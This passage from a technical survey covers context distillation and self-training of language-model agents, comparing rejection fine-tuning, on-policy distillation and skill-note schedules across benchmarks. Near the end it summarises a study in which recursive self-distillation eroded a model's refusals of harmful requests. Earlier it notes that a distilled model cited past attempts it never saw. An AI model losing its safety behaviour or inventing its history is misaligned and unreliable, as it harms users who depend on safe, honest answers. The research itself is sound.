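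The researchers who wrote the hints are experienced at prompting language models and knew the benchmarks well. Each benchmark has a fixed set of tools, and the researchers did not train one agent on both. Llama-3.1-70B dates from 2024, and a newer model may handle a long prompt better, leaving less accuracy for training to recover.

### The version closest to rejection fine-tuning

In an ablation, Alakuijala and colleagues kept only the trajectories in which the hinted teacher solved the task, then trained the student without the hints on the teacher's tokens, using the ordinary cross-entropy loss. This did slightly worse than training it to match the teacher's probabilities.

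The two losses are closely related. Suppose the teacher gives a certain token a probability of 0.7. Matching probabilities gives the student that figure directly, along with the figures for all the alternatives. Under cross-entropy, the student sees only the token that the teacher happened to sample, which will be this one in 70% of cases. Averaged over many samples, the cross-entropy loss is

−Σᵥ P(v) log S(v),

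which differs from the KL divergence only by a term that does not depend on the student. Before any filtering, both losses therefore pull the student towards the same probabilities, but cross-entropy does so with more noise. This matters more when there is little data, as in the later rounds with their few dozen faulty steps.

The small difference implies that rejection fine-tuning with the hints hidden can move most of their benefit into the weights. A developer doesn't need the teacher's full probabilities for this, which take more storage than text and are often unavailable when the teacher is a commercial model.

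The ablation provides much less evidence about the filter. If the hinted teacher did as well on the training tasks as on the test tasks, the filter removed only about 3% of the trajectories on ToolQA and 11% on OfficeBench. The slight drop in performance could come from the noisier training loss or from discarding those trajectories, because the ablation changed both at once.

The hints had a much larger effect on how many attempts succeeded. With tool descriptions alone, the untrained model solved 17.2% of the OfficeBench test tasks, so a filter would have kept about one attempt in six. With best practices added, it would have kept almost nine in ten. The study did not train a model on the successes from tool descriptions alone, which would have shown how much the best practices contributed to the trained agent's performance.

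### Removing tool descriptions from the prompts of small models

Tool descriptions are a natural thing to remove from prompts because they are long and seldom change. In *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning*, Shemla, Yakobe and colleagues (2026) removed a catalogue of 23 industrial maintenance tools from the prompts of Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3-4B, shortening the prompt from about 2,400 tokens to 128. The models had to plan which tools to call, in what order and with which arguments.

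The models were trained by supervised fine-tuning with the help hidden, not on their own filtered successes. About 1,200 of the training examples paired the benchmark's reference plans with the original questions or paraphrases of them. Another 500 or so were facts about the tools, which Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote with the full catalogue in view, and about 100 examples combined plans with records of their execution. The reference plans contain solutions as well as the information in the catalogue.

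The table gives results for Gemma on 30 test scenarios. Tool match measures the overlap between the tools in the model's plan and those in the reference plan, from 0 to 1. The plan score is a judging model's rating from 1 to 5.

| Training | Catalogue in prompt | Tool match | Plan score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0 | 1.88 |
| None | Yes | 0.47 | 2.88 |
| Tool facts only | No | not given | 2.59 |
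| Plans only | No | 0.636 | 3.90 |
| Tool facts and plans | No | 0.635 | 3.60 |

The retained share for the last row is 135% by tool match, but the trained model had seen more than a thousand examples of correct plans, while the untrained model had only the catalogue. The model trained on tool facts alone is a better guide to how much of the catalogue moved into the weights. Its retained share is 71% by plan score, although it also had fewer training examples. Adding the facts to the plans brought no clear benefit. The score fell from 3.90 to 3.60, but a second run on the combined data scored 3.88, so the drop is within the variation between runs.

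Shemla and colleagues did not test the trained models with the catalogue back in the prompt, which they leave to future work. They also scored the plans without carrying them out, except in a pilot with ten scenarios.

Training substantially harmed the models' other abilities. On 100 general multiple-choice questions, Gemma's accuracy fell from 84% to 67% and Qwen's from 75% to 46%. Using an adapter with a quarter of the rank raised Gemma's result only to 69%. Memento No More found no such loss, possibly because its student learned from a hinted copy of itself, whereas these models learned from reference plans and another model's text. But its model was also many times larger and was given different tests, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

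## Distilling an agent's own attempts: software repair and text games

In Memento No More, people wrote the hints. An agent can also produce its own help by attempting a task several times with the record of its earlier attempts in the prompt. Experience Distillation, a method from July 2026, tries to move the benefit of these records into the weights without running the task again. On 749 software tasks, it kept 64.8% of the improvement without the records in the prompt, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same records kept only 3.8%. The 3.8% figure is weaker evidence against rejection fine-tuning than it looks, because rejection fine-tuning would use different data.

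### How the agent collects experience

A software task consists of a code repository and a report of a bug or a missing feature. The agent edits the code and submits a repair, which a verifier accepts or rejects. After a rejection, the agent tries again with the earlier attempts still in its prompt. The researchers ran this process 8 to 12 times per task, with up to ten attempts per run. They kept only runs that ended in an accepted repair after at least one rejection, and picked one of these at random for each task. The selected runs average about 60 turns and 82,000 tokens.

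The agent's edits stay in the repository from one attempt to the next. In one task, from the mapping application MapStore2, clicking an x should have removed a filter from a table but didn't. The agent's fifth attempt made the x send an empty value to clear the filter, but another part of the program ignored empty values. The sixth attempt changed that part and passed, so the accepted repair combined edits from both attempts.

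In the text games, the agent types commands such as "go west" and collects points. One game, *Detective*, is about the murder of a mayor. Each attempt lasts up to 100 steps. The game then restarts, but the record of the attempt stays in the prompt. The six main records hold 6 to 12 attempts each and average 84,000 tokens. The procedure for collecting game records does not filter for success.

### How the records become training examples

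The teacher and the student start as the same model. For each of many points in the recorded attempts, the method does the following:

1. It gives the teacher the history h up to that point, together with the experience E.
2. The teacher reasons about the situation and writes a new decision a, which may differ from the recorded one.
3. The method deletes E and trains the student to produce a from h alone.

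The loss is the ordinary cross-entropy

−Σₜ log π(aₜ | h, a₁ … aₜ₋₁),

summed over the tokens of a decision drawn from the teacher's distribution π₀(a | h, E). As in other context distillation, nothing checks whether the decision is right. In the MapStore2 task, the teacher's decisions included both edits from the accepted repair and two ideas that the agent had already tried without success.

Each branch stops after one decision. Going further would require a response from the environment, either by running it or by having the model imagine the response. The researchers tested the second option, and the imagined responses were poor. In *Detective*, the model wrote that dancing was impossible in a closet and then awarded ten points for it, so the teacher chose to try singing next. On this game, the retained share was 19% with long imagined continuations, 68% with two decisions separated by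 one imagined response, and 87% with a single decision.

Using a separate training example for every branch is slow because each example repeats a long history. The researchers therefore had the teacher write its decisions at successive points one after another, and packed them into a single sequence. This is an approximation, since later decisions follow earlier ones that the agent never carried out. Packing replaced 4,096 examples with 128 sequences and cut the total time by more than a factor of ten, while the average game score stayed about the same (43.1 before, 43.8 after).

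Matching the teacher's full probabilities instead of its sampled tokens made no clear difference either, with average scores of 43.4 and 43.1. This comparison changed only the loss, unlike the similar one in Memento No More, so it is better evidence that a developer doesn't need the teacher's probabilities.

### Scores without the experience

Software scores are percentages of tasks solved, either in a single attempt or at least once in ten attempts. Game scores are percentages of the maximum points, averaged over six games.

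| Model | Experience in prompt | Software, 1 attempt | Software, 10 attempts | Text games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | No | 5.3 | 31.9 | 18.5 |
| Untrained | Yes | 76.4 | 86.4 | 45.6 |
| Fine-tuned directly on the records | No | 8.0 | 39.8 | 17.8 |
| Experience Distillation | No | 51.4 | 80.9 | 43.8 |

On the software tasks, distillation retained (51.4 − 5.3) / (76.4 − 5.3) = 64.8% of the gain with a single attempt and 90% with ten attempts. Direct fine-tuning retained 3.8% and 14%. On the games, distillation retained 93% of the average gain, while direct fine-tuning left the model slightly worse than before.

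These scores come from the same tasks and games that supplied the experience. For software, the researchers reset the repository before testing, but the record in the prompt still ends with an accepted repair. That record largely reveals the answer, as the marked answers in STaR do. The 76.4% therefore measures how well the model can reassemble a solution it can see, and the 51.4% measures how much of that solution it remembers after training.

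The results do show that specific facts can move into the weights. At one point in *Detective*, the distilled model rejected a restaurant as a "deadly trap" because it had died there in "previous attempts", although its prompt contained no such attempts. A model trained on the same game with reinforcement learning, when in the same position, proposed exploring a street that the game had just described as a dead end. The distilled model's memory was accurate in this case, but it had also learned to cite attempts that were not in its prompt, and in an unfamiliar game that habit could lead it to invent them.

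Retaining this much required a lot of training text. As the researchers increased the number of packed sequences per recorded attempt from 1 to 16, the retained share on the software tasks rose from 31.8% to 64.8%. With 16 sequences, the teacher's text was 2.79 times as long as the 61.7 million tokens of recorded experience, or about 230,000 tokens per task. The amount of text can't explain the advantage over direct fine-tuning, though. With one sequence, the teacher's text was only 0.17 times as long as the records, and distillation still retained eight times as much as direct fine-tuning.

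### New tasks and further cycles

The researchers also tested the distilled software model on 494 tasks that they had kept out of both collection and training.

| Tasks | Untrained, 1 attempt | Distilled, 1 attempt | Untrained, 5 attempts | Distilled, 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 494 | 4.6 | 8.8 | 20.4 | 26.1 |
| 278 from unfamiliar repositories | 4.7 | 8.9 | 21.4 | 27.2 |
| 216 from familiar repositories | 4.5 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 24.7 |

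The success rate nearly doubled, but it rose by only 4.2 points, compared with 46.1 on the training tasks. The untrained model found the two sets about equally hard, so roughly nine tenths of the improvement on the training tasks seems to be specific to them. The rest apparently reflects a general skill, since the model improved as much in unfamiliar repositories as in familiar ones. That skill could come from practice at software repair rather than from the content of the records. The comparison includes only the untrained and distilled models, and a control for practice would have helped to separate these two explanations.

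For games, the researchers repeated the process for five cycles. In each cycle, the latest model made four new attempts at each of six games, trained on the result and discarded the records. The average score rose from 7.1 to 47.0 after 20 attempts per game. Elsewhere in the study, the untrained model averages 14.7 on the same six games, so this experiment probably started from a weaker checkpoint. The steady rise is encouraging because self-training over several rounds can collapse, as the next section describes.

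The base models are in-house, so outsiders can't repeat these experiments on the same weights.

### Fewer attempts than reinforcement learning

The researchers trained the same base models with reinforcement learning on the same tasks. On the software tasks, PPO reached 17.7% after 505 attempts per task and was still improving slowly when training ended. On the six games, GRPO's average score peaked at 29.9 after 240 attempts and fell to 26.0 by the time training ended at 448 attempts.

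The researchers conclude that collecting experience and distilling it matches reinforcement learning with at least 9.6 times fewer attempts. Dividing PPO's 505 attempts by 9.6 gives about 53 per task, which fits the 8 to 12 collection runs. The comparison therefore seems to include discarded runs, as it should. It covers only attempts in the environment, not the computation needed to generate millions of tokens of teacher text.

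A toy experiment illustrates why GRPO needs so many attempts. An agent presses three coloured buttons in a row, and only one of the 18 possible sequences earns a reward. When the rewarded sequence was one the model already produced often, GRPO raised its success rate from 60% to 100% in eight updates. When the rewarded sequence was red, red, green, it never appeared in groups of 256 samples, so GRPO had nothing to learn from. The model kept trying the same few sequences. Uniformly random guesses would almost certainly have found the right one, since the chance of missing it 256 times is (17/18)²⁵⁶, or less than one in a million. An agent that sees its failures in the prompt can rule them out one at a time, which guarantees success within 18 attempts.

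### Why letting the student write the text failed

On-policy context distillation, in which the student writes the training text, retained only 9.1% and 0.4% of the improvement on two games, while the standard method retained 96.7% and 98.4% with equal computation. The researchers suspect that a student without the experience rarely makes the decisions that the experience supports, so the teacher has few chances to reinforce them.

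The loss makes this worse. The on-policy version minimises the reverse KL divergence, Σᵥ S(v) log [S(v) / P(v)], where S is the student's probability for token v and P the teacher's. Suppose there are two possible commands, and the teacher gives the right one a probability of 0.9 while the student gives it 0.001. Training on the teacher's text raises the score behind that command in proportion to P − S, or 0.899. Under the reverse divergence, the increase is proportional to

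S(v) × (KL − log [S(v) / P(v)]) = 0.001 × (2.29 + 6.80) = 0.009,

about a hundredth as much. The on-policy method therefore works well for adjusting what a student already does and poorly for teaching it something it would almost never do.

Ye and colleagues found on-policy distillation slightly better than the older kind, but their experiments made few such demands. Their notes listed general lessons from other problems. Their games, Frozen Lake and Sokoban, have only four moves, so an untrained student often makes the right one by chance.

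### What the direct baseline implies for rejection fine-tuning

The direct baseline learned from software records that had passed a filter, since each ends in an accepted repair. But the filter applied to whole records, and each also contains between one and nine rejected attempts, which rejection fine-tuning would discard. The accepted attempt comes after the rejected ones in the same text. If the researchers trained on the records in that form, the model learned to produce the final repair with its earlier failures in its context, and was then tested without them.

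Keeping only the accepted attempt would not have solved the problem, because the repository already contained earlier edits when that attempt began. In the MapStore2 task, a model that imitated only the sixth attempt would learn to let empty values through but not to send one, so it would make only half the repair when starting from the original repository.

A proper test would be to reset the repository, let the agent attempt the task again with the record in its prompt, keep the attempts that pass, and delete the record before training. At a success rate of 76.4%, eight attempts per task would yield about six accepted trajectories. The researchers did not run this version. It would need more runs of the environment, which their method is meant to avoid, but it would use the same loss and have more reliable targets. It could well retain a similar share on the training tasks.

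Rejection fine-tuning can improve a software agent on tasks it has not seen. *SWE-smith* (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter agent on a stronger model's successes, and Golubev and colleagues list that agent at 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 14.3% before training. The training trajectories start from a clean repository and make sense without any hidden record.

### Filtered successes with the help hidden

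Three related studies come closer to the missing experiment. In *Counterfactual Distillation*, Ge, Fu and colleagues (2026) have an agent review its attempt, pick the step where it went wrong and write short advice. They restore the environment to that step, and the agent decides again with the advice in its prompt. The student then learns the new decision without seeing the advice, much as in Experience Distillation. A second loss trains the student to imitate successful trajectories, including those the agent reached with advice. This is a form of rejection fine-tuning in which the advice is hidden from the student.

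On ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, Ge and colleagues compared this second loss alone with both losses together. Qwen2.5-7B solved 27.7% of the tasks in one attempt after imitating successes alone and 27.9% with the revised decisions added. The share of tasks it solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from 59.3% to 62.0%. Two other models showed the same pattern. Adding unfiltered revisions thus seems to widen the range of things an agent tries without making a single attempt more reliable.

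Ge and colleagues also tested the earlier argument that training with notes in the prompt transfers little to a prompt without them. They trained two models on the same revised decisions, one with the advice left in the input and one with it removed, then tested both without advice. On Sokoban, the starting model solved 58.3% of the puzzles in one attempt, the model trained with the advice left in solved 60.2%, and the model trained with it removed solved 65.3%. Leaving the advice in lost nearly three quarters of the gain. On WebShop, single-attempt scores did not clearly differ, but with 128 attempts the model trained with the advice removed scored higher (89.2% compared with 84.8%).

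Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, add a success filter to a similar procedure. After a poor first attempt, the model writes a reflection and tries again with the reflection in its prompt. If y₂ is the second attempt and r₂ its reward, one part of the loss is

−1[r₂ > 0] log π(y₂ | x),

where the bracket equals 1 for a rewarded attempt and 0 otherwise. The input x contains the task but not the reflection. Qwen3-4B reached an average reward of 0.87 on Sokoban, compared with 0.06 for ordinary reinforcement learning with similar computation, and 0.56 compared with 0.45 on a question-answering task. However, the method also applies reinforcement learning to both attempts and to the reflection. The ablations remove the reflection or the store of past reflections but keep the imitation step, so its contribution is unknown.

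The closest test in software repair found a much smaller gain. Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, adapted this method by training Qwen3.5-4B on its successful retries, with the reflection hidden, and on the reflections that led to those retries. They compared this with several alternatives on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks did not appear in training.

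| Training | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 44.2 |
| Successful retries with the reflection hidden | 45.6 |
| Successful revisions with the first attempt kept in the input | 46.8 |
| The model's own attempts, unfiltered | 47.0 |
| GRPO | 48.0 |
| Explanations of its own attempts only | 49.2 |

Hidden reflections raised the score by 1.4 points, or seven tasks, and the model trained on its own unfiltered attempts did slightly better. That model is a rough control for practice, so there is no sign that the reflections improved performance on new tasks. With 500 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the order of the methods is uncertain. Light and colleagues suggest that retries written with a reflection in view are off-policy once the reflection is removed. A simpler explanation for the small gain may be that a reflection on one failed repair mostly concerns that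 repair. That would also explain why Experience Distillation gained 46 points on the tasks it had practised and only four on new ones.

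## Repeating the process over several rounds: web-research agents

An agent gains new experience whenever it works, so a developer may want to move that experience into the weights repeatedly. A June 2026 study did this for three rounds with web-research agents built on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. On WebWalkerQA, a test of finding facts by browsing websites, every version improved in the first round, but two versions of the smaller model finished the third round below their starting score. Those two and the steadiest version all used rejection fine-tuning with the notes hidden, so filtering for successes is not enough on its own to prevent such a decline.

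### The loop

Each round has four steps.

1. The current model attempts research questions from a pool of 15,000. It can search the web, open pages, run Python, look up papers and read files, for up to 100 steps per question.
2. A language model summarises the trajectories into notes.
3. A teacher, which is the current model with the notes in its prompt, provides training targets for a student that doesn't see them.
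4. The student becomes the current model, and the next round begins.

The notes can be instance-level or principle-level. An instance-level note records what happened in one trajectory, such as which pages the agent opened and what it found there. A principle-level note records only a reusable strategy, such as confirming a date on a second site, or a common mistake. Gains from principle-level notes lasted longer over the rounds.

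Other experiments also suggest that raw records are of little help. When Ye and colleagues put earlier solutions in the prompt, Qwen3-8B's accuracy in mathematics fell from 75.1% to 70.5%, while general lessons drawn from such solutions raised it to 77.4%. Dong, Ye and colleagues (*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on Sokoban with the help hidden. Its score rose from 7.5% to 7.8% when the help consisted of raw game records, and to 21.4% when the help consisted of extracted lessons.

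The teacher can have one fixed set of notes in its prompt for the whole task, or a selector can pick relevant notes at each step.

The training can follow either of two regimes from the first section. In on-policy context distillation, the teacher corrects the student's own attempts. In rejection fine-tuning with the help hidden, which is off-policy, the student imitates the teacher's successful trajectories.

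### Gains and collapses

The table gives the percentage of WebWalkerQA questions that each student answered correctly without notes. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 16.6% and the 8-billion-parameter model 21.8%. All these versions used principle-level notes.

| Model | Author of the notes | Notes given to teacher | Regime | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
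| 4B | Qwen | Fixed set | Off-policy, filtered | 21.0 | 18.7 | 8.5 |
| 4B | Qwen | Chosen at each step | Off-policy, filtered | 29.0 | 28.5 | 30.0 |
| 4B | DeepSeek-V4 | Fixed set | Off-policy, filtered | 25.9 | 31.0 | 12.8 |
| 4B | DeepSeek-V4 | Fixed set | On-policy | 29.0 | 22.5 | 19.9 |
| 4B | DeepSeek-V4 | Chosen at each step | Off-policy, filtered | 30.6 | 30.7 | 33.1 |
| 4B | DeepSeek-V4 | Chosen at each step | On-policy | 35.0 | 32.4 | 31.5 |
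| 8B | DeepSeek-V4 | Chosen at each step | Off-policy, filtered | 32.9 | 31.8 | 34.6 |
| 8B | DeepSeek-V4 | Chosen at each step | On-policy | 33.9 | 31.5 | 32.2 |

How the teacher received its notes mattered most. With DeepSeek-V4's notes and filtered imitation, the smaller model averaged 31.5% over the three rounds when the selector chose notes at each step and 23.2% when the teacher used a fixed set.

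The fixed set seems to have taught the agent to stop too early. The agent answered without searching in 63.82% of cases, but never did so when the selector chose the notes. The researchers attribute this to the fixed set showing the agent advice about finishing a task before it has started searching. A filter that checks only the final answer lets lucky guesses through, unlike the weather project's filter in the first section, which also required a call to the relevant tool.

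The notes may explain less of the first-round gains than they appear to. DeepSeek-V4's notes raised the untrained 4-billion-parameter model's score from 16.6% to 25.9%. After one round of filtered imitation with notes chosen at each step, the model scored 30.6% without notes, a retained share of 151%. But the untrained model averaged only 2.5 turns per question, so training on almost any set of successful searches would probably have helped. The study has no practice control to test this.

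### Whether the trained model can still use notes

Each student also has to be a good teacher in the next round, so the researchers tested each trained model a second time with the current notes in its prompt. The next table compares that score with the score of the next student, which had no notes. All figures are for the 4-billion-parameter model on WebWalkerQA after filtered imitation.

| Notes | Round 1 model with notes | Round 2 student | Round 2 model with notes | Round 3 student |
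|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, fixed | 19.9 | 18.7 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| Qwen, chosen at each step | 32.1 | 28.5 | 31.3 | 30.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4, fixed | 28.1 | 31.0 | 14.1 | 12.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4, chosen at each step | 31.5 | 30.7 | 34.6 | 33.1 |

Each student's score was within four points of the score its predecessor had reached with notes. The third row shows why the second test is necessary. After round 2, that model scored 31.0% without notes, its best result so far, so a removal test alone would have suggested there was no problem. But it scored only 14.1% with notes, and the next student fell to about that level.

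The models lost more of their ability to use notes than the researchers suggest. The researchers conclude that choosing notes at each step preserves this ability, and the WebWalkerQA scores fit that conclusion. But on GAIA, a set of 103 questions for general-purpose assistants, adding DeepSeek-V4's notes lowered the steadiest version's score from 29.8% to 22.6% after round 1 and from 30.1% to 24.7% after round 2. This resembles the harm that Wang, Chen and colleagues found when they put a distilled context back in the prompt. The next student still scored higher without notes each time, perhaps because the filter had removed the teacher's failures.

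### Correcting the student or imitating the teacher

With notes chosen at each step, on-policy training led on WebWalkerQA at first, but after round 3 filtered imitation was ahead on all three tests for both models. The gaps on WebWalkerQA were small (1.6 and 2.4 points), but on GAIA they were 7.7 and 5.9. On BrowseComp-ZH, a hard Chinese-language test, the larger model scored 6.6% after filtered imitation and 1.4% after on-policy training, compared with 4.5% before any training. GAIA has few questions and scores on BrowseComp-ZH are very low, so filtered imitation's consistent lead is better evidence than any single gap.

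The researchers argue that on-policy corrections come too late. If the student has already followed a useless lead for several steps, the teacher can improve the next step but can't show how a well-planned search would have gone. A teacher that acts from the start can use the notes to plan the whole search, and the filter keeps only the searches that worked.

On-policy training also made the trajectories much longer. After one update, the student averaged 21.9 turns per question, compared with 4.5 for the teacher. Several papers describe a similar problem within single answers. *Demystifying OPD* (Luo, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) found that on-policy distillation can suddenly produce long, repetitive outputs, and traces this to an objective that implicitly favours them. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) found that when a teacher model took over an answer in which the student had begun to repeat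 itself, the teacher continued the loop in 93% of cases. The two models then agree about the next token, so the loss does little to discourage the repetition. An agent's repeated searches could have the same cause, but the web study did not test this.

In the web study, changing the regime also changed whether there was a success filter, so the study can't separate the two effects. Gao, Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy*, compared the regimes without a success filter. Their teacher and student started from the same checkpoint, and only the teacher saw written guidance. They also separated the steps leading up to an action from the beginning of the action itself, which on-policy training combines. Each can come from the teacher or the student. The table gives the percentage of tasks that Qwen3-8B solved without the guidance.

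| Earlier steps by | Current action by | ToolQA | OfficeBench | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 17.2 | 7.0 | 37.2 | 6.6 |
| Teacher | Teacher | 81.7 | 70.9 | 69.7 | 70.2 |
| Student | Teacher | 81.1 | 74.8 | 71.7 | 73.3 |
| Teacher | Student | 79.8 | 71.7 | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Student | Student | 74.5 | 65.9 | 60.8 | 58.9 |

Fully on-policy training did worst in all 12 combinations of model and environment, so the advantage of teacher-written trajectories does not depend on a filter. But in 10 of the 12, training worked best when the student made its own mistakes and the teacher then wrote the next action in full. Memento No More used this method in its later rounds.

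In these results, the damage came mostly from half-written actions, which weakens the argument that the student's flawed situations are the main problem. When the teacher had to continue from the student's reasoning and half of its command, the share of appropriate continuations fell from 80.2% to 56.2%. More than 80% of the student's histories contained an uncorrected error, compared with fewer than 20% of the teacher's, but those errors gave the teacher something to correct. A developer who repeats the process could therefore let the student act, have the teacher write whole actions where the student went wrong, and check whether the corrected attempts succeed.

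The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports that pure on-policy distillation became unstable on long software tasks. The developers first trained the student on expert trajectories, then switched to on-policy training and left out the later part of any trajectory that drifted too far from the teacher.

In the versions with a fixed set of notes, filtered imitation did worse than on-policy training, ending at 12.8% compared with 19.9%, perhaps because the student copied its teacher's tendency to answer without searching.

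### Which model wrote the teacher's trajectories

The web study's main text describes the teacher as the student with notes in its prompt, but according to an appendix, DeepSeek-V4 generated the teacher's trajectories. If the appendix is right, filtered imitation was partly ordinary distillation from a much stronger model. The comparison with on-policy training would also be unfair, because matching token probabilities normally requires the teacher and student to share a vocabulary, and DeepSeek-V4's differs from the student's.

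The scores mostly support the main text. If DeepSeek-V4 had written the trajectories in every round, their quality should have stayed about the same, and students trained on its successes would be unlikely to have fallen to 8.5% or 12.8%. Each student also scored close to what its predecessor scored with notes, which would be a strange coincidence if DeepSeek-V4 had written all the trajectories.

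GAIA provides some evidence the other way. With DeepSeek-V4's notes chosen at each step, students scored 7.5 and 8.6 points higher than their predecessors had with notes. With Qwen's own notes, the differences were −0.9 and +1.3. DeepSeek-V4 may have contributed more than notes in that first version, although better selection of notes or the filter could also explain the gap. The version with Qwen's notes is the safer guide to what a model can learn from itself. It stayed at about 30% on WebWalkerQA for three rounds without improving further. A run with DeepSeek-V4's trajectories and no notes would have shown how much imitating the stronger model contributes.

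### Where on-policy training works well

The strongest results for on-policy context distillation come from shorter tasks. Ye and colleagues used it to remove medical instructions and safety instructions from prompts, testing three models on each. It scored 1.1 to 5.3 points higher than off-policy distillation in five of the six comparisons and 0.2 points lower in the sixth. Their off-policy baseline had no success filter, so these results don't show that on-policy training beats rejection fine-tuning with hidden help. They also chose each model's checkpoint by its test accuracy, which makes the scores somewhat too high.

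In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), the teacher is a copy of the model that is given a worked example for each question. One experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on facts about natural disasters that happened after its original training. The self-distilled model answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after ordinary supervised fine-tuning and 91% for the original model with the right article in its prompt. On questions that used the new facts indirectly, self-distillation scored 98% and supervised fine-tuning 80%. On-policy training can therefore move facts into the weights, at least when the teacher is given both the article and the answer.

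Shenfeld and colleagues also trained one model on three skills in turn. It kept the earlier skills, while a model trained with supervised fine-tuning lost them, which fits the earlier evidence that on-policy data reduce forgetting. To check whether the gains came from the better teacher, they trained another student on the same teacher's own outputs for a tool-use task, and it did worse than the on-policy student. But each of these tasks needs only a single answer, so the experiments don't test whether a student stays on track over twenty turns.

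The method also needs a model that can make good use of its prompt. It did worse than supervised fine-tuning on a model with 3 billion parameters, but seven points better on one with 14 billion. The smaller web agent may have been a weak teacher because it gained little from its own notes, which raised its score only from 16.6% to 18.5% before training.

On-policy training can also improve a model over several rounds. Dong and colleagues used nearly the same loop as the web study on two grid games. Success rose from round to round, and by the third round Qwen3-1.7B's answers on Frozen Lake had shrunk to about 70% of their original length. Games lasted at most five turns, and during training the student wrote only one turn from a recorded position, so its trajectories could not grow longer. Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) reported rising scores over five cycles of text games in *Sample-Efficient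 Learning from Agent Experience*, but they also trained on single decisions, which the teacher wrote.

Repetition is riskier when the teacher changes after every update. On Sokoban, Ye and colleagues reached 53.9% with a frozen teacher but 18.8% when teacher and student shared the same changing weights. Shenfeld and colleagues also saw training diverge with shared weights. Their frozen teacher was stable but fell behind the student, so they used a slowly moving average of the student's weights as the teacher. In the web study, the teacher changed only between rounds, which left time to test it with notes before training the next student.

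Repeated training can also change behaviour that task scores don't measure. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on its own answers to 20 harmful requests, all of which it initially refused or answered safely. The teacher was the current model with the word "Excellent" added to its prompt, and there was no success filter. Over repeated off-policy updates, the model's compliance with new harmful requests rose from 31% to 97%, while its mathematics and instruction-following scores held up. On-policy training usually did less damage. The researchers suspect that the added word slightly changes the first few tokens of an answer, and that each update amplifies the change because the trained model becomes the next teacher. Filtering for correct answers might not prevent this, since training on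 specially selected harmless questions also raised compliance, to 83%.

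## Withdrawing skill notes during reinforcement learning

In the web study, a teacher with notes supplied the training targets for a student without them. In reinforcement learning, an agent can instead practise with notes in its own prompt until the developer removes them. Several papers from 2026 train agents this way, mainly on ALFWorld and WebShop, the household and shopping tasks from earlier sections, and then test them without notes. Most of these agents lose little performance when the notes are removed. But none of the papers compares them with agents trained by rejection fine-tuning with the same notes and tested the same way, and agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning without notes sometimes score just as high.

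### SKILL0's schedule

*SKILL0* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a library of skill notes, short pieces of advice grouped into files by kind of task. The advice in one note for cleaning tasks is to take the object straight to the nearest sink. The agents learn by GRPO. The method draws the notes and the agent's history as an image to save tokens, so the agents are vision-language models.

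A schedule limits how many files the prompt may contain. With N files and N_S stages, the limit in stage s is

M(s) = ⌈N (N_S − s) / (N_S − 1)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. ALFWorld has six files and training has three stages, so the limits are 6, 3 and 0, and the agent spends the last third of training without notes.

A second rule can remove files sooner. Every ten training steps, the method computes each file's helpfulness, which is the agent's accuracy on matching validation tasks with notes minus its accuracy without them. It drops any file whose helpfulness is zero or less, then keeps the most helpful of the rest, up to the limit.

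The table gives the percentage of tasks solved before and after training.

| Model and test | Before, no notes | Before, notes | After, no notes | After, notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, ALFWorld | 17.6 | 23.8 | 87.9 | 86.3 |
| 3B, WebShop | 6.3 | 18.4 | 66.4 | 64.1 |
| 7B, WebShop | 7.8 | 24.2 | 74.2 | 71.9 |

After training, the agents did slightly better without notes, although the difference on WebShop is only three of 128 tasks. The retained share on ALFWorld is over 1,100% because the notes barely helped the untrained model and most of the gain came from practice. The first control in the next table, an agent that never had notes, gives a better measure of the notes' contribution. It solved 78.9%, so the notes added 9 points.

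| Files allowed at each stage (3B, ALFWorld) | Tested with notes | Tested without notes |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 0 | 86.3 | 87.9 |
| 0, 0, 0 | – | 78.9 |
| 6, 6, 6 | 85.9 | 72.6 |
| 6, 4, 2, 1, 0 | 70.3 | 71.1 |
| 6, 3, 0, unhelpful files kept | 81.6 | 78.9 |
| 6, 3, 0, files chosen at random | 76.6 | 62.9 |

The agent that always had notes did worse without them than the agent that never had any. Removing the notes lowered the first agent's success rate from 95.2% to 25.8% on tasks that involve heating an object, but raised it from 81.3% to 85.7% on tasks with two objects. RetroAgent's condition for transfer, that training with and without notes pushes the weights in similar directions, may therefore hold for some kinds of task and fail for others.

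Lu and colleagues argue that removing notes in small steps keeps training stable, but the most gradual schedule in the table did worse than using no notes. If its five stages were equally long, the agent trained without notes for only a fifth of the time, which may have been too little. The agent in the last row should also have spent its final stage without notes, yet it still lost 13.7 points when they were removed.

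### Notes that make no difference

SKILL0 drops a note once it stops raising the agent's accuracy. The agent may have learned what the note contains, or it may fail with or without the note. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Gain*, measured how often such rules confuse the two cases. They ran Qwen3.6-27B with and without each of 844 notes from a public library. A rule like SKILL0's, which drops a note when the gain is zero or negative, removed 45.4% of the notes that the model could do without and 53.4% of the notes for tasks on which the model did badly either way.

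Wang, Yao and colleagues recommend checking the score without the note and retiring the note only if that score is high. They acknowledge that a training schedule has a different purpose from a library, since it eventually removes every note. The confusion could still matter early in training. In SKILL0's runs, helpfulness started low, rose as the agent learned to follow the notes, and then fell again. A file that seems useless at the start may be one the agent can't use yet.

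### SKILLC and credit for unaided success

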